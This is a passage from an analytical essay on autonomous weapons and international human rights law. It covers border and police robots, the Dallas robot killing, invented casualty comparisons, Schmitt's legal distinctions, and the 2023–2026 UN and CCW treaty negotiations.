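Precaution is also mostly the planners' responsibility. They can put up lights and signs, record the warning in the languages people speak there, and station a guard nearby to walk over and talk to the man. They have to consider people who cannot respond normally, such as someone who is deaf or drunk. The robot can carry out much of this plan, but it cannot arrest the man, so if nobody else is there, the planners have removed the usual alternative to force.

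Necessity is much harder to judge, because it depends on whether the man is an imminent threat and whether anything milder than a bullet would stop him. Software may well identify the object better than a tired guard could in the dark, and it will probably keep improving. But a man with a rifle may be a hunter, or a deserter who wants to hand it over. To find out, a guard would look at how he holds it, shout something else, and see what he does. A machine could try this too, but it would be inferring a stranger's intentions from very little evidence, and a mistake could kill him.

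If the object turns out to be bolt cutters, the man threatens only a fence, so proportionality forbids shooting him dead, even if he gets across as a result. A programmer could write that rule into the machine. It is harder to write a rule for a man with a rifle on his shoulder and a child behind him, because someone must weigh the danger he poses against the risk to the child.

The software may also treat some people as more dangerous because of their clothes or skin colour, particularly if its makers trained it on records of past arrests at the border. Engineers can measure this bias by running the software through thousands of simulated encounters, which they cannot do with a guard. They would still have to decide which differences in treatment are acceptable.

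If a robot kills a man, investigators will need an account of what happened. UN Human Rights expects a report on any injury to include the reasons for using force and the steps taken to avoid it. The robot's video may be better evidence than a guard's memory. It will show what the man did, but it may not show why the software classified his actions as a threat. The UN guidance also makes every officer responsible for "his or her decisions and actions", but here no officer decided to shoot.

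The European Court of Human Rights considered a cruder version of this fence in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v Germany* (2001). It accepted the convictions of senior East German officials over deaths at the border between the two Germanies, where East Germany had used mines and devices that fired automatically when someone touched a wire. The Court held that these devices, because they worked automatically and indiscriminately, together with orders to protect the border at all costs, had flagrantly infringed rights in East Germany's own constitution. The ruling suggests that officials who approve an automatic border weapon can go to prison for what it does. It does not decide the case of the man with the crutch, because a modern robot would discriminate far better than a tripwire.

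### A robot that can afford to wait

Supporters of police robots can reply that the robot need not judge the man's intentions. It has no life to defend, so its designers can make it wait until he shoots, whereas a frightened guard might fire too early. In 2013, Heyns made a similar point about soldiers. Under the 2019 guidance, officers should also delay contact if this makes violence less likely and endangers nobody.

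This is a good reason to send a robot, but not to arm it. A guard may shoot to save his own life, but if the man fires at a robot that stands alone, he is damaging police property, and the law does not allow anyone to kill him for that. Lethal force becomes lawful only when another person is in danger, and that person may die if the robot waits. The robot would then have to judge quickly, with the same uncertainty as a guard. A robot with a remote operator can also wait, because it too keeps officers away from the fence.

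The operator might still be too slow in some cases, such as when a gunman is about to kill a hostage and the radio link fails. This is awkward for Heyns, because his own "protect life" principle allows killing one person to save another, as the machine would be doing. To reject its use here, he has to rely on dignity and personal judgement, as he did for war. Such cases are probably rare, however, and a government that buys armed robots for them will also have the robots when there is no such emergency.

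The best-known killing by a police robot, in Dallas in July 2016, did not involve autonomy. A gunman had killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, police drove a bomb-disposal robot towards him and detonated an explosive on its arm. The police chief, David Brown, said he had seen no other option.

A lawyer can dispute this because the robot was in no danger, the man was cornered, and it is debatable whether he was an imminent threat at the moment of the explosion. But investigators could ask Brown what he knew, what else he had considered and why he did not wait longer, whereas in the fence case they could ask only people who had never seen the man.

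Dallas also influenced later policy. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed itself a week later after protests. Under that policy, officers would still have made the decision to kill. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch still referred to the "expected use" of autonomous weapons in law enforcement, almost eleven years after Heyns predicted it.

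## The 2021 chapter on autonomous force and the debate on war since

The rules for police allow very little use of autonomous weapons, because an officer needs a reason for shooting a particular person. In war, the enemy's uniform is often enough reason to shoot, so an autonomous weapon could in principle comply with the law. Chapter 19 of *The Right to Life under International Law*, "Autonomous Use of Force", discusses whether such weapons would be bad for the right to life in war.

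### Chapter 19 and its author

Casey-Maslen and Heyns's *Autonomous Use of Force* (2021) is a 15-page chapter between one on pollution and one on slavery. The publisher's page for the chapter lists both men as authors, but this is weak evidence that they wrote it together, because the publisher also credits both with the book's index.

The title page and Heyns's foreword both present Casey-Maslen as the book's sole author. In the acknowledgements, Casey-Maslen thanks Abi Dymond for her contribution on less-lethal weapons to the policing chapter, and two students for research on children and on violence against women, but he does not credit Heyns with any chapter. Chapter 19 is therefore Casey-Maslen's work, and it would be a mistake to quote it as Heyns's view.

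The full text of the chapter is not freely available. According to the publisher's public summary, it "discusses dispassionately" whether anyone can be certain that autonomous weapons are "unequivocally negative" for the right to life when armies fight with them.

That wording sets a high bar for critics of the weapons. Someone could answer no without endorsing the weapons, since they might still believe that the weapons would probably lead to loss of life. The question also leaves out policing, where autonomous weapons may also become commonplace, according to the summary. The summary does not give Casey-Maslen's answer, but the word "dispassionately" suggests that he did not think Heyns's argument from dignity had already settled the matter.

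### Counting wrongful deaths

One approach is to compare how many people an army would kill wrongfully, meaning in breach of the law of war, with and without the machines. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose soldiers choose the targets in 100 attacks and wrongfully kill 12 people. Autonomous weapons carry out the same 100 attacks and wrongfully kill 8, because they identify targets more accurately and do not panic. An army that could use these weapons but refuses would have to justify the four additional deaths.

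However, the army may launch more than 100 attacks, because the weapons put none of its own soldiers in danger and one operator may be able to launch dozens of them. If the number of attacks doubles, the machines wrongfully kill 16 people, four more than the soldiers did, even though each attack is safer. The death tolls are equal at 150 attacks, so a machine that cuts the error rate by a third saves lives only if the number of attacks rises by less than half.

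But more attacks do not always mean more harm. The second hundred attacks might replace artillery fire that would have wrongfully killed ten people, in which case the comparison should be between 16 deaths with the machines and 22 without them. Working out the weapons' effect requires knowing what the army would have done without them, which is mostly guesswork.

Drones running the same software also share its faults. Other gunners don't usually repeat a tired gunner's error, but a thousand drones can all make the same mistake. Suppose the army makes 100 attacks a year, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that a bad update makes the drones identify farmers carrying tools as fighters. If this kills 100 people before anyone stops it, it adds an average of five deaths a year, which brings the machines' total to 13, one more than the soldiers'. But in 19 years out of 20 the army would see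 only 8 deaths and conclude that its machines were safer. However, engineers can correct a fault in every drone at once, which nobody can do with soldiers.

All of these figures depend on someone finding out which deaths were wrongful. When a soldier shoots the wrong person, comrades often see it, but a drone strike on a house far behind the front may have no witness on the attacker's side. Suppose soldiers and machines each wrongfully kill 12 people, and investigators identify all of the wrongful killings by soldiers but only two in three of those by machines. The official record would then show 12 and 8, and the machines would wrongly appear to have saved four lives. Machines might instead improve investigations by recording everything, as Heyns noted in 2013, but only if the army keeps the recordings and hands them over.

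The answer probably also depends on the weapon. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea has little chance of killing a civilian, unlike a small drone that hunts people in a town. If the test is the number of wrongful deaths, it is hard to be certain that autonomous force is either good or bad for the right to life in every war.

Heyns did not think the number of deaths should decide whether full autonomy is acceptable. Heyns (2017) wrote that the prospect of machines that save many lives "will haunt the debate", but he rejected full autonomy even in that case. He would still reject it if the machines' wrongful deaths fell from 8 to zero.

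This is partly a disagreement about which deaths are wrongful. Suppose the 100 autonomous attacks also kill 200 enemy soldiers whom the law of war allows the army to target. The count above excludes these deaths, but on Heyns's argument they may be arbitrary too, because no person properly decided on them. The total would then be 208. Heyns did not make this calculation, but someone who shares his view can answer yes to the chapter's question before seeing any casualty figures.

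### An unlawful weapon or an unlawful use

In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, relied on the distinction between an illegal weapon and the illegal use of a weapon. A weapon is illegal in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires, or if it is of a nature to cause fighters unnecessary suffering. Otherwise, legality is judged for each use, and a weapon does not become illegal just because armies often use it illegally.

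Autonomy does not by itself make a weapon fail either test. A bullet causes the same wound whether a person or a computer aimed it. Even a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians might be lawful in a desert where there are no civilians. Similarly, Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at military targets inside a city, but an army could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert.

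Under Schmitt's approach, many wrongful deaths would be evidence against the commanders who used the weapon, but would not necessarily make the weapon illegal. States can still ban a lawful weapon by treaty if they think armies will misuse it.

This seems right as an account of existing law, but it gets harder to apply the longer a weapon operates. Someone decides on every shot from a rifle, but if a commander releases a drone for three days over a front line that villagers cross to reach their fields, the release may be the only human decision. The commander then has to judge in advance whether every later attack will be lawful. Schmitt's approach can deal with this by treating the release as unlawful if the commander cannot make that judgement, which in practice would amount to a limit on autonomy.

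The UN Human Rights Committee was more cautious in General Comment No. 36. Paragraph 65 requires states that develop, buy, sell or use weapons to consider the effect on the right to life. Under the same paragraph, states should not field autonomous weapons, "either in times of war or in times of peace", unless someone has established that their use is lawful.

The word "unless" puts the burden on the state that wants the weapon, but the Committee does not say who must be satisfied or what evidence would be enough. A defence ministry with test results like the 8 and 12 above might claim to have met the condition. Its critics would ask about the number of attacks and the risk of shared faults, and the paragraph does not specify whether those matter.

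Human Rights Watch reads more into the Committee's remark that such weapons lack human compassion and judgement, describing both in its April 2025 report as "necessary to uphold the right to life". If that is correct, a machine without them could never meet the Committee's condition, and the Committee would have had little reason to set one. The organisation makes a better argument from the Covenant's history, saying that the negotiators understood "arbitrary" to cover unjust as well as unlawful acts, which also supports Heyns's position.

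The report covers six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. Its least familiar argument is about privacy. Human Rights Watch expects developers of AI-based weapons to need mass surveillance to train and test them, which could violate people's right to privacy before the weapons are used.

Human Rights Watch accepts that the rules of distinction and proportionality can determine which killings in war are arbitrary, but doubts that machines could apply them. In policing, it thinks a machine is unlikely ever to interpret people in context as well as a person does. That prediction is risky given how fast AI has improved, but the organisation's case does not depend on it. In a passage that Common Dreams quoted, Human Rights Watch wrote that the dignity concerns would remain even if the weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes".

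Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that by nature operate without meaningful human control, and those that target people. Armies could keep the rest if they met certain conditions, such as ensuring that operators understand how the weapon works and limiting where and for how long it operates.

The ban on targeting people goes further than Heyns did in 2017. It would probably cover even his example of a weapon that enters a building to kill one identified commander, because the weapon would still use its sensors to find the commander and kill him without further approval.

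### Existing law or a new treaty

States have argued about such a treaty mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every decision needs consensus. India, Israel, Russia and the United States used that rule to block proposals, according to Inter Press Service. Other states therefore took the subject to the UN General Assembly as well, which decides by vote. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons received 152 votes in favour in December 2023. A second resolution a year later led to consultations in New York in May 2025.

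The consultations covered human rights as well as security and ethics, whereas the Geneva talks had concentrated on humanitarian law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told UN News (2025) that international law should ban machines with fully delegated power to take a human life. But the Assembly did not replace the Geneva talks. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) called that year's resolution "a modest approach" that tried to support the Geneva group without prejudging its results.

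Support for negotiations in Geneva was growing too. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the group's draft, and by August 2026 the number had passed 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported in March. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, already expected states to miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty.

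The group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch described it to diplomats the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes the weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, and requires human judgement and control. It also covers ways to reduce risk and hold people accountable. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

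In den Bosch linked the requirement of human control to the law "applicable in armed conflict". He did not mention policing, which Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to cover. A treaty built on this text might therefore leave out the situations where the right to life restricts autonomous weapons most.

At the same meeting, Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that the weapons had "big advantages" that could reduce harm in war. It agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

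Russia's claim about reducing harm addresses only accuracy, the first step of the count above, and not how many more attacks an army might carry out or how often the machines might fail together. The legal argument has some merit, since existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. But that law does not specify how much a commander must know about a machine's future targets, and two states could give very different answers. For this reason, Austria objected to "a myriad of national approaches".

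The United Kingdom, which in 2013 had opposed even a moratorium, welcomed the September text and wanted talks to continue on the basis of humanitarian law. China supported further rules, as long as states agreed on them by consensus.

The convention's 128 parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

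The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. Thöni expected the next talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate instead, so Schmitt's distinction may well come up again.

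The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", in a statement quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have committed to working on a text but a single government can still block agreement on it.

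Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the UN framework. Human Rights Watch had already recommended a forum that decides by vote. Such a process would probably produce a stronger treaty sooner, but the states most likely to build the weapons could refuse to join. The treaty against anti-personnel landmines was negotiated in a similar way, and several European members have recently left it because they feel threatened by Russia.

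### Autonomous weapons in current wars

In 2021, while diplomats were still debating autonomous weapons, UN experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Kargu-2 drones, which their makers had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The experts did not establish that any of these drones had killed someone while acting on its own.

The clearest recent account concerns a one-off test in mid-2024, in which Ukrainian forces used fully autonomous drones to target Russian soldiers. *New Scientist* reported the test in June 2026, and the law professor Sari discusses the article in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*. The information came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who was well placed to know about such a test but also had a commercial interest in the technology.

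Farge reports alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but does not name a particular weapon or attack. The director of Stop Killer Robots said armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". The quoted phrase can also cover software that only recommends targets to a person. A drone's wreckage may not show whether a pilot chose the target alone, a pilot followed a software recommendation, or the drone selected the target itself.

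None of this is enough to replace the invented figures above with real ones. One test does not give an error rate, and the armies that could calculate one have military reasons to keep it secret. The lack of evidence makes it harder for both sides to be certain, including governments that say the weapons will save civilians.

Casey-Maslen now runs the Geneva Academy's IHL in Focus project, which reports on how the parties to major armed conflicts treat humanitarian law. In February 2026 he discussed it in Voss, Casey-Maslen and Patja's *The State of IHL* (2026), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare. He said respect for that law had been declining for more than 20 years. Lawfare's introduction lists drones and possible new treaty rules among the topics, but drones usually have human pilots, so this does not show that he has taken a new position on autonomy.

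The decline he described could make machines look better in comparison with soldiers. If soldiers break the law more often, the 12 wrongful deaths in the example might become 20. But a government that tolerates unlawful attacks by its soldiers may also give its machines loose rules about whom to attack, and it is unlikely to investigate the machines' attacks any more carefully.
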